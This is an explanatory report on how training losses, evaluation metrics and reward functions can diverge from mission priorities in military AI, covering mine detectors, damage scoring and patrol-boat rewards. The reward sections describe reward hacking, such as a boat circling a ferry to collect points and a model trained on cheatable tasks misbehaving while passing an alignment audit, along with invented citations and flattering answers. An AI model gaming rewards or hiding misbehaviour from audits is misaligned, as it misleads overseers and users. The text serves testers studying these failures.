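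These calculations assume that the test mines are a random sample of those in the lane. They also apply only to the average miss rate over all mines, so a model can meet the limit while missing most mines of a rare type. If that type matters, it needs a separate limit and 59 test mines of that type.

### Decision-focused learning

Weights work well when the divers can decide about each contact separately, but less well when one decision affects another. Suppose the divers have time to search only one of two areas before ships enter both. The northern area contains 5 mines and the southern area 4. One model predicts 9 mines in the north and 8 in the south, and another predicts 4.4 and 4.6. The second model's predictions are far more accurate, but divers who relied on them would search the southern area and leave 5 mines instead of 4.

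Decision-focused learning trains a model on the consequences of the decisions that follow from its predictions:

loss = harm from the decision based on the predictions − harm from the best possible decision

In the example, the model that predicts 9 and 8 has a loss of 0, and the more accurate model has a loss of 1 mine. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite Wilder and colleagues (2019) and Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) as evidence that designing losses around decisions can improve results on particular tasks.

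Like a count of missed mines, this loss usually doesn't change when the predictions change slightly, so researchers train on smoother approximations. Training may also require solving a planning problem, such as scheduling a dive team, for every batch of examples. Because training fits the model to one planning problem, predictions that led to good decisions may lead to bad ones if the navy adds a second dive team or a faster drone. The predictions of 9 and 8, for example, might lead to bad decisions if the divers had to estimate how long each area would take.

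A simpler version adds a third option to each decision, such as sending a drone for a second look. Finocchiaro and colleagues tested this on loans, where the lender could postpone a decision at a fixed cost. Training a neural network with a loss built from the costs of all three decisions reduced the average cost from 0.66 to 0.49. They compared it with a network trained on ordinary cross-entropy and not adjusted after training, so the result does not show that the cost-based loss was necessary.

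### Weighted losses compared with a new threshold

Finocchiaro and colleagues also directly compared special losses with threshold adjustment. They used an artificial dataset and public records on loans, students and diabetes, and set the cost of the worst error at five times that of the mildest. They trained a linear model and a four-layer neural network with each method. The losses they tested were weighted cross-entropy and a piecewise-linear loss built from the costs, which stops penalising an example once it is safely on the correct side of the boundary. The table gives the average cost on test data.

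| Task and model | Cross-entropy with adjusted threshold | Weighted cross-entropy | Piecewise-linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, linear | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| Artificial data, network | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.303 |
| Loans, linear | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Loans, network | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Students, linear | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| Students, network | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
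| Diabetes, linear | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes, network | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

Both special losses clearly helped the linear model on the two-class tasks, artificial data and loans. With the network, most of the advantage of weighted cross-entropy disappeared, and the remaining difference on loans was within the margin of error. This agrees with the theory that a special loss matters less for a flexible model.

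The students and diabetes tasks have three classes, and their results are less consistent. Weighted cross-entropy was the worst method for the network on students. With three classes, an error's cost depends on which wrong answer the model gives, and a single weight per class cannot represent this. On diabetes, adjusting the network's thresholds did not change its cost, so the search for good thresholds may have failed. None of the tasks had a cost ratio near 50, and the four-layer network is tiny compared with modern image-recognition networks.

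Musayev compared threshold tuning with class weights and SMOTE on 45 two-class tasks. Tuning the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.067 on average for the three types of model that accepted class weights. Using inverse-frequency weights and retuning the threshold gave a smaller gain of 0.055. SMOTE with a tuned threshold was worse than tuning alone for those three types, but for a small neural network it raised F1 by 0.170, compared with 0.035 for tuning alone.

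Musayev judged every method by F1 and acknowledged that realistic costs might change the ranking, so the results are weak evidence about missed mines. Thirty of the tasks used artificial data, and the paper is a preprint by a single author. Its more general warning is still well supported. SMOTE lowered the F1 of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, by 0.023 on a widely used card-fraud dataset, but raised random-forest F1 by 0.092 over the 45 tasks. A contractor's claim that a method "works for rare targets" therefore needs evidence from the programme's own data.

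### When retraining is worth the cost

If a new threshold and recalibration are not enough, retraining with weights is most likely to help when the model is small, it ranks contacts badly near the mission threshold, and the cost ratio will stay roughly the same. It is less likely to help a large network that fits its training data perfectly, or a model that must serve both the quick survey and the convoy.

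Losses built around decisions are worth considering when divers, drones or time are so limited that choosing one contact means leaving another. Even then, a programme can first try combining ordinary probabilities with a better planning tool, which it can update without retraining the model when the number of divers changes.

The improvement also has to be large enough to measure. Suppose a retrained model finds 4 test mines that the current model misses, and misses 1 that the current model finds. At a ratio of 50, the net gain of 3 mines is worth 150 wasted dives. But if two equally good models disagreed on 5 mines, the split would be 4 to 1 or more uneven 3 times out of 8. If they disagreed on 15, a split of 12 to 3 or more uneven would occur less than 4 per cent of the time, so that result would be a much better reason to pay for the new model. With only 100 mines in the test set, a programme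 may need to collect more before it can decide.

If the programme accepts the retrained model, the contractor should record the threshold together with the class weights, the share of mines in the training data, any focal loss setting and any correction to the scores. Without that record, the next person to adjust the threshold may apply the commander's ratio a second time.

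## Averages over many classes, detections and measurements

A mine detector gives one of two answers, so a single cost ratio is enough to weigh its misses against its false alarms. Other military systems choose among many labels, draw boxes around objects or estimate positions. Developers usually summarise these systems' performance with an average, which can improve while the most serious errors become more common.

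### Cost matrices

Suppose a drone's software labels each vehicle on a road as a tank, an armoured carrier or a civilian bus. Confusing a tank with a carrier hardly matters if the commander would respond to both in the same way, but reporting a bus as a carrier could lead to an attack on its passengers. A cost matrix gives the harm for every combination of true class and reported class, measured here relative to the harm of confusing a tank with a carrier.

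| True class | Reported as tank | Reported as carrier | Reported as bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Carrier | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Bus | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The matrix doesn't have to be symmetric. Reporting a carrier as a bus lets an enemy vehicle pass, which this commander considers a tenth as bad as reporting a bus as a carrier. To score a model, a tester multiplies the number of errors of each kind by that error's weight in the matrix and adds up the results. The next table shows this calculation for two models that labelled the same 1,000 vehicles, including 200 buses.

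| | Cost of each error | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and carriers confused with each other | 1 | 120 | 30 |
| Carriers reported as buses | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Buses reported as carriers | 200 | 1 | 12 |
| Accuracy | | 87.4% | 95.5% |
| Total cost | | 420 | 2,490 |

Model H makes about a third as many errors as Model G but causes almost six times as much harm. A commander who refuses to assign a value to civilian deaths can remove those entries from the matrix and set a limit instead. If the limit is 1 in 100 buses reported as a military vehicle, Model H fails with 6 in 100, while Model G's observed rate is 0.5 in 100.

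As with two classes, engineers can apply the costs after training if the model gives accurate probabilities. The system then reports the label with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable one. With this matrix, it should report "bus" whenever the chance of a bus is above about 9 per cent. The matrix can also include a column for referring the vehicle to an operator. If a referral costs 2, the system should refer the vehicle when the chance of a bus is between about 1 per cent and 90 per cent, report a military vehicle below that range, and report a bus above it.

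The main difficulty is filling in the matrix. Three classes need 6 costs, but 60 classes need 3,540, which is more than a commander can be expected to give in an interview. Programmes therefore either group the classes or use a standard average.

### Macro-averages and micro-averages

A micro-average pools the counts from all classes before calculating a score, so common classes dominate it. A macro-average calculates a score for each class and takes the plain mean, so every class counts equally. The table shows the difference for two models that each label 80 tanks, 15 carriers and 5 buses.

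| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks labelled correctly | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Carriers labelled correctly | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Buses labelled correctly | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Micro-averaged recall | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Macro-averaged recall | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The micro-average is higher for the model that mislabels four of the five buses. When every object has exactly one true label and one reported label, each error is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another. Micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal accuracy, so a contractor who reports all four provides no more information than one who reports only accuracy.

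The macro-average is better for the buses here, but it does not reflect the commander's priorities either. One more correct bus raises it 16 times as much as one more correct tank, only because the test set has 16 times as many tanks. With 40 buses, the factor would be 2. The macro-average also does not depend on which wrong label the model gives, so reporting a bus as a tank counts the same as reporting it as a civilian lorry.

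Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, scored an invented model that was wrong about every object but still had a macro-averaged precision of 0.73. The model used only 3 of the 11 labels. Its precision was 0 for those 3 and undefined for the other 8, which the scoring convention counted as 1. A tester should therefore ask for the confusion matrix, which shows how often each combination of true and reported label occurred and can be used to calculate all these scores.

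### Scoring with a tree of classes

Hierarchical scoring gives partial credit for answers that are close to the truth, without needing thousands of separate penalties. It was one of the research topics in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which summarises a Pentagon-funded university partnership's work for the operational test office. Laura Freeman, who led that work, also co-wrote the paper by Lanus and colleagues, which sets out several hierarchical scoring metrics.

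Testers first arrange the classes in a tree. For the road example, "vehicle" at the root divides into "military" and "civilian", "military" divides into tank and carrier, and "civilian" into bus and car. They give each branch a weight so that the weights on any path from the root to a final class add up to 1. One of the metrics then compares the path to the true class with the path to the reported class:

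score = (weight of shared branches − weight of unshared branches + 2) / 3

Suppose the two root branches weigh 0.9 each and the four below them 0.1 each. A correct answer scores 1. A tank reported as a carrier shares a branch of 0.9 and has two unshared branches of 0.1, so it scores (0.9 − 0.2 + 2) / 3 = 0.9. A bus reported as a carrier shares no branch and scores 0, so this serious error loses ten times as much credit as the mild one. The root branches would have to weigh 0.995 each to reach the commander's factor of 200.

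A tester can therefore calculate the relative weight a tree gives to each error, as with F1. The tree is less flexible than a full matrix. It gives the same score to a bus reported as a carrier and a carrier reported as a bus, although the commander considers the first error ten times as bad.

How the tree groups classes matters as much as the weights. Lanus and colleagues point out that in a DNA study, mistaking a house cat for a dog may be worse than mistaking it for a jaguar, while the reverse is probably true for a camera that warns of dangerous wildlife. An engineer might group military and civilian lorries under "lorry" because they look alike. The metric would then give only a small penalty for confusing the two, even though this is the mistake the commander most wants to avoid.

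A model can also give a general answer such as "military vehicle" when it is unsure. Lanus and colleagues used invented models that labelled 1,100 objects to test how their metrics treat such answers. The cautious model's answers tended to be too general, and the aggressive model's tended to be too specific. The last three rows are tree scores, adjusted so that a correct answer scores 1 at any level.

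| | Always wrong | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-averaged F1 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Most weight near the root, adjusted for the true label | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Most weight near the final classes, adjusted for the true label | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Most weight near the final classes, adjusted for the reported label | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

F1 cannot distinguish the cautious model from the aggressive one, while which one the tree scores favour depends on the weights. The tree scores can also mislead, since in the last row the model that is always wrong beats the cautious one. Lanus and colleagues advise care in designing the trees and leave choosing the weights and testing on real data to future work. For a programme with five or six classes, a cost matrix is probably easier to explain to a commander and harder to get wrong.

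### Mean average precision for object detection

An object detector has to find things in an image as well as name them. It draws a box around each object and gives the box a score. Mean average precision is the usual metric. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. For each class, sort the model's boxes from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Count a box as a hit if it overlaps a real object of that class closely enough. The measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and a common minimum is 0.5.
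3. At each hit, calculate the precision of the list down to that point. Add these precisions together and divide by the number of real objects, which gives the average precision for the class. Objects that the model never finds add nothing.
4. Take the mean over all classes.

Some versions of average precision smooth the precision values first, but that makes no difference in the following example. An image contains four lorries. Detector J's first two boxes are hits and it finds nothing else, so its average precision is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. Detector K alternates between false alarms and hits until it has found all four lorries. Its precision at every hit is one half, so its average precision is also 0.50. Detector J misses two lorries, while Detector K misses none but raises four false alarms. A commander who considers a miss more than twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer Detector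 K, even though their average precision is the same.

The overlap rule can also penalise a detector that finds its target well enough for the task. Suppose a lorry covers 20 by 10 pixels, and the model draws a box of the right size but 4 pixels too far along and 3 pixels too far to the side. The boxes share 112 pixels and together cover 288, an overlap of 0.39. The metric counts this as a missed lorry and a false alarm, although an operator who looked at the box would see the lorry at once. If the task is only to cue an operator, a tester can rescore the detections and count a hit whenever the centre of the box is within a set distance of the target. Tight boxes matter when software measures a ship's length from the box, counts vehicles parked side by side, or points a camera with a narrow field of view at the target.

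The mean over classes hides errors too. The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran a detection contest called xView1 that ended in 2018. According to DIU's *xView Challenge Series*, the images contained more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes, ranging from cars to airports. If a detector's average precision for one vital class falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the mean over 60 classes falls by only 0.005. A gain of just over 0.005 in each of the other classes would more than offset this. The contest's published scoring code, *xView1 baseline*, also reports average precision for each class and separately for rare and common classes. A programme office can ask a contractor for the same breakdown.

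### The xView2 scoring rule

DIU's next contest, xView2, asked competitors to compare satellite images from before and after a disaster, find the buildings and grade the damage to each. The intended users included the US disaster agency FEMA, California's fire department and the World Bank. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset, which grades each building as no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. About three-quarters of the buildings are undamaged.

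*RescueNet* (2020), which cites the contest's website, gives the scoring rule as

score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × harmonic mean of the four damage F1 scores

In *Fully convolutional Siamese neural networks for buildings damage assessment from satellite images*, Khvedchenya and Gabruseva (2021) describe their own entry and give the same two weights. Under these weights, an extra point of F1 for grading damage is worth 2.3 times as much as an extra point for finding buildings.

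The harmonic mean stops a competitor from ignoring any grade. A program that always answers "no damage" gets zero for the whole damage part of the score. DIU's baseline model recognised only about 1 in 200 of the buildings with major damage. Its F1 scores for the four grades, in order of severity, were 0.66, 0.14, 0.01 and 0.47, which have an ordinary mean of 0.32 but a harmonic mean of 0.03. Gupta and colleagues summarised the model's performance with a weighted F1 of 0.27, which does not reveal the failure on major damage.

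But the harmonic mean is most sensitive to the damage grade with the lowest F1 score. Suppose a later model's F1 scores are 0.9 for no damage, 0.5 for minor damage, 0.7 for major damage and 0.8 for destroyed. A small improvement on minor damage then raises the overall score 2.56 times as much, or (0.8 / 0.5)², as the same improvement on destroyed buildings. A rescue team looking for trapped people would probably want improvements on destroyed buildings to count more.

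The rule also ignores how far apart two grades are, so it can penalise a near miss more than a gross error. This example uses the same four F1 scores and the dataset's building counts, and assumes that buildings are equal in size and that the model reports each grade about as often as it occurs. Grading one destroyed building as "major damage" then lowers the score about 1.7 times as much as grading it "no damage". Both errors lose a hit in the destroyed class, but the first adds a false alarm to a grade with about 30,000 buildings, where it has more effect than it would among 313,000 undamaged ones. By contrast, the loss function for DIU's baseline model penalised a prediction more the further it was from the true grade.

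Competitors labelled pixels and the scoring rule counts pixels, so a warehouse that covers 2,000 pixels affects the score as much as 20 houses of 100 pixels each, whether or not the buildings were occupied.

The metric influenced how competitors trained their models. Khvedchenya and Gabruseva selected checkpoints by the evaluation metric. They also gave the three damaged grades a weight of 3 in their cross-entropy loss because those grades were rare. In one comparison, the weighting raised F1 for damage from 0.710 to 0.725 and lowered F1 for finding buildings from 0.877 to 0.872, so the contest score rose from 0.760 to 0.769. The weight was the same for minor damage and destroyed buildings, so it did not reflect any difference in harm.

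DIU's use of a generic rule was reasonable, because the eight organisations it lists as end users are unlikely to share one cost matrix. DIU reports that the winning models reached an "80% damage assessment success rate", which it does not define, and that responders used the top solutions in the 2020 California wildfires. An agency that needs to know how many destroyed buildings a model would miss has to run the model on labelled images and apply its own cost matrix.

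### Errors in measurements

Some models estimate a quantity, such as a target's position, and every estimate has some error. The choice of average determines how much a large error counts compared with several small ones. In this example, two models each locate five vehicles.

| | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors (metres) | 10, 10, 10, 10, 60 | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Mean absolute error (metres) | 20 | 25 |
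| Mean squared error (square metres) | 800 | 625 |
| Vehicles within a search radius of 15 m | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Vehicles within a search radius of 30 m | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Absolute error favours Model L and squared error favours Model M. Under squared error, the one error of 60 m counts as much as 36 errors of 10 m, compared with 6 under absolute error. Neither metric matches the needs of a patrol that searches a fixed area around the reported position. For a patrol that can search 15 m in every direction, an error of 60 m is no worse than one of 16 m, and Model L is clearly better. If the patrol can search 30 m, Model M is better. The tester has to get the search radius from the concept of employment before choosing the metric.

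The European Space Agency's 2020 *spotGEO Challenge*, a contest for software that finds objects in orbit, combined the two approaches. ESA counted an object as found if the predicted position was within a set number of pixels of the true position, ranked entries by F1, and used mean squared error only to break ties. Locating objects more accurately than the tolerance required therefore had almost no influence on who won.

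The same choice matters more during training, because it changes what the model predicts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a vehicle will cross a river at one of two bridges 10 km apart, with a 60 per cent chance of using the northern one. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average position, 4 km south of the northern bridge, where there is no crossing and a patrol would miss the vehicle. A model trained on absolute error learns to predict the median, which is the northern bridge.

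Both losses penalise overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If a model predicts how many hours a lane will take to clear, an underestimate may leave a convoy waiting at sea, while an overestimate only delays its departure. Engineers can instead use a quantile loss, which penalises the two kinds of error differently. If underestimating by an hour is nine times as bad as overestimating by an hour, the best prediction is the number of hours within which the clearance has a 90 per cent chance of finishing.

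### Average performance and the worst group

Averages over conditions raise a similar problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 mines are on sand and 100 are in mud. One model finds 95 per cent of the mines on sand and 40 per cent of those in mud, or 895 in total. A second model finds 90 per cent of those on sand and 80 per cent of those in mud, or 890 in total. Their average recall differs by half a percentage point, but the second model finds twice as many mines in mud.

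If ships will use the whole area, every missed mine adds to the risk, so the first model is better because it misses fewer. If one convoy has to pass through a muddy strait, the average is irrelevant and the second model is much safer. A requirement that specifies only average recall doesn't determine which model is better for the mission. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developmental testers work with requirements writers to make requirements testable. At that stage, they can ask for a separate minimum recall in mud.

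Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it tends to produce the first kind of model. Worst-group training instead minimises the highest average loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_G(θ))

where L₁ to L_G are the average losses for each of G groups, such as sand and mud. In practice, the algorithm measures the loss for each group as training proceeds and increases the weight of the groups that are doing worst.

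This can never give a lower average loss on the training data than ordinary training, which minimises that average directly. In the example above, it misses 5 more mines in 1,000 overall. The loss in recall will be small if the model is flexible enough to learn both conditions, and larger if improving on one means getting worse at the other. A programme can measure it by having the contractor train the same model both ways and comparing recall for each group on new data.

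Worst-group training has several weaknesses. If sonar can't detect deeply buried mines at all, the loss on those mines stays high whatever the algorithm does, and training sacrifices performance on other mines without improving detection of the buried ones. Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing each group's loss with the best that any model has achieved on that group. In a large network, the effect of the extra weight may also fade, as Byrd and Lipton found for class weights. The method also protects only the groups that someone has listed, so if nobody recorded which mines were in mud, the algorithm cannot give them priority.

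Small groups are as hard to test as rare types of mine, and looking for the worst of many groups makes this harder. Suppose a model's true recall is 80 per cent in each of 20 conditions, and testers have 20 mines for each. The model has about an even chance of finding 12 or fewer mines in at least one condition, which would look like a serious weakness. Before asking for retraining, testers should repeat the test with new mines in the condition that had the lowest recall.

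Even the worst group's score is an average, and a model may fail on one recording while succeeding on another that looks almost the same. The guidebook lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends using formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, alongside physical testing. For example, engineers might try to prove that no change in brightness of up to 2 per cent can switch a model's label for an image from the correct "bus" to "carrier". The proof would cover every change within that limit, including the worst one, but it would apply only to the original images and not to fog, mud or a new paint scheme.

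## Reward functions in reinforcement learning and generative models

A mine detector learns from labels that give the right answer for each contact. Nobody can label every turn of a patrol boat or every sentence of an intelligence summary with a right answer, because many choices may be acceptable and their value may only become clear later. Developers often train systems for these tasks on a reward instead, which is a number that scores what the system did and that the algorithm tries to maximise. Like a loss function, a reward is a training objective that can differ from the commander's priorities.

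### A reward for a patrol boat

In reinforcement learning, the software in training, called the agent, observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. At first it acts more or less at random, usually in a simulator. Over many attempts, the algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, which gives an action for every situation. The agent normally learns to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

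total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an unmanned boat has a six-hour shift. The designer gives it 2 points for inspecting each vessel in the harbour and 20 points for inspecting a distant strait that smugglers use. The boat can either inspect one harbour vessel every hour, or sail for five hours without reward and inspect the strait in the sixth.

| Discount factor per hour | Total for staying in the harbour | Total for sailing to the strait |
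|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

The boat's best choice between the harbour and the strait changes at a discount factor of about 0.83. A commander might agree that inspecting the strait is worth ten harbour inspections, approve the reward of 20, and still receive a boat that never leaves the harbour because of the discount factor used in training. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the discount factor can shift priority between immediate and long-term rewards, and that the mission will influence which value is chosen.

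A tester also needs to know how often the agent acts. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward five minutes away keeps only 5 per cent of its value if the boat makes a decision every second.

Penalties work in the same way. If the designer subtracts 5 points whenever the boat passes within 50 metres of another vessel, the boat will still take a short cut that close if it allows three more inspections, worth 6 points. The commander may have meant the distance as a rule, but the penalty only offsets the points from two and a half inspections. Designers who want a rule can raise the penalty until breaking the rule never increases the total reward, or add separate software that blocks the manoeuvre whatever the agent has learned.

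### The reward as a metric

The guidebook calls the reward function "the natural metric for model performance", on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward. Another section warns testers about reward hacking without defining it, but gives the example of an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which reward hacking means that a policy earns a high score on a stand-in measure but performs worse at the real goal.

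If the simulator counted an inspection each time a vessel came within camera range, the patrol boat could collect rewards by circling a moored ferry. It might log ten inspections an hour and earn 120 points in a shift without discounting, six times the reward for inspecting the strait.

The guidebook's two statements are compatible if the reward measures only how well the agent has learned what the designer asked for. A boat that earns 5 of the 20 available points needs more training. But the designer can't tell from the reward that they asked for the wrong thing, because the boat that circles the ferry scores highest.

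A better metric does not always make a better reward. An experienced coastguard officer may judge patrols better than any formula but cannot watch the millions of simulated patrols that training may require. Catching a smuggler is closer to the mission than inspecting vessels, but if it happens once in a thousand patrols, the agent has little to learn from. A measure also stops being an independent check once the agent trains on it. If the designer starts to reward the number of different vessels inspected, the boat may spend its patrols in a crowded marina, and the tester will need another measure to detect this.

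The guidebook tells testers to have developers list operationally relevant measures that were not used in training or evaluation. For the boat, these might include the share of the patrol area it visited and the number of planted intruders it found. If the reward rises during training while the boat finds fewer intruders, reward hacking is a likely cause. Testers should also watch recordings of the highest-scoring patrols, where an exploit is most likely to appear. They should not compare total rewards from different contractors, because doubling every term in a reward function doubles the total without changing the boat's behaviour.

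Routine tests can miss misbehaviour that results from flawed training tasks. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on 80 tasks chosen because the model could cheat on them. The model then misbehaved in situations very different from those tasks, but in a standard behavioural audit and many other evaluations it appeared as well aligned overall as before. Naboulsi also cites Zhong and colleagues (2026), who examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that 16 per cent had exploitable loopholes.

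### AlphaDogfight and Air Combat Evolution

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it at gun range within a narrow cone ahead of the agent's own aircraft. The teams wrote their own training rewards, but they had a strong incentive to base them on this scoring rule. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none.

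Heron's agent often attacked head-on with its gun. Air Force training rules restrict such attacks because the aircraft may collide at high speed. The contest did not enforce those rules, so the agent was not penalised for breaking them. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the mission. In a war, a commander might accept the risk of collision for a quick kill, but the same tactic would be dangerous in an agent meant to train with human pilots. The 5–0 result does not show which of these missions the reward should have served. The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to get from its sensors.

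The trials were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which later put agents in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to an April 2024 announcement by DARPA and the Air Force, the crews began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

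This is good evidence that the agents stayed out of immediate danger, but weaker evidence that their reward reflected the safety rules. Flight limits in other software, or a cautious test plan, could produce the same result. A tester would learn more from a count of rule violations in each flight, including those too minor for the safety pilot to intervene, reported separately from the number of fights won.

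### How human preferences become a reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, with cross-entropy as the loss. Developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

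probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose raters prefer a confident answer to a hedged one three times out of four. The reward model learns to score the confident answer about 1.1 points (ln 3) higher. If the raters did not check the facts, that higher score does not depend on whether the answer is true.

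According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. This would be a serious problem for a model that reviews a staff's own assessment of the enemy, because officers might reward it for confirming what they already believe.

### Grading that rewards guessing

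Right-or-wrong grading can have a similar effect even when every grade is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who is unsure should always guess. They argue that the same incentive helps explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents confidently.

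Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer if

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90 per cent. The same kind of calculation sets the decision threshold of a mine detector. The 2025 paper's examples, which testers may want to copy, include a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but the paper's formula gives 3.

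Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the consequences for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table shows scores with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

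| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions | −4 | −51 |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy than the other model but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It is the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than about 4 per cent as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal (a penalty of 1), both models have negative scores, and the user would do better to ask neither.

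In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluating models for accuracy discourages developers from reducing hallucinations. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025, first as usual and then with a simple check in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

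| | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score at a penalty of 1, without check | Score at a penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. But it removed more wrong answers than right ones, so it raised every model's score when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. Subtracting the scores from the accuracies shows that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent of all questions.

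Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Without the check, this raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, even with the rule stated, and would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. Newer models may be less overconfident. The study used default settings and was not a controlled comparison between models.

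### Does the reward cause the guessing?

The mathematics proves that guessing improves expected scores under right-or-wrong grading, but it doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from that grading. Some false statements originate earlier, in next-word training. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the training text contains no errors, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should after this training be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, they expect the model to invent at least 20 per cent of all birthdays. Post-training can reduce such errors, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that preference training has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers can also resist the incentive to favour guessing, as OpenAI did when it released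 GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

*The System Hallucination Scale* credits Xu and colleagues (2024) with proving a stronger claim, that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are closer than they look, because a model that declines every difficult question makes no false statements but also leaves those questions unanswered. A user still has to decide how much error to accept in return for more answers.

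Naboulsi tried to separate a lack of knowledge from the incentive to look well informed. The experiments used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine that called for citations. A third of the questions had a well-known correct citation, a third had a real but obscure one, and a third had none. Across twelve versions of openly available models, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after. Asking for sources sharply increased invented citations in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

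A scoring model given only surface features, with no information about whether citations existed, rated the post-trained answers higher 86 per cent of the time, largely because they contained more citations. This shows that a grader that does not check citations would reward invented ones. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the incentive to invent was strongest, and this did not happen. The models may have been following the instruction to supply sources. Naboulsi's conclusion on whether invented citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require changing the reward during training. The study is a preprint by one author, and one person labelled the answers used to check its automated judge.

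### Intelligence summaries and staff work

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model to summarise 50 reports about a bridge and cite a source for every statement. None of the reports identifies the unit guarding the bridge. If the people who rated the model's earlier drafts preferred complete summaries and did not open the sources, training may have favoured naming a plausible unit over leaving the unit out. If the summary does name one, the officer would have to open the cited report to discover the error.

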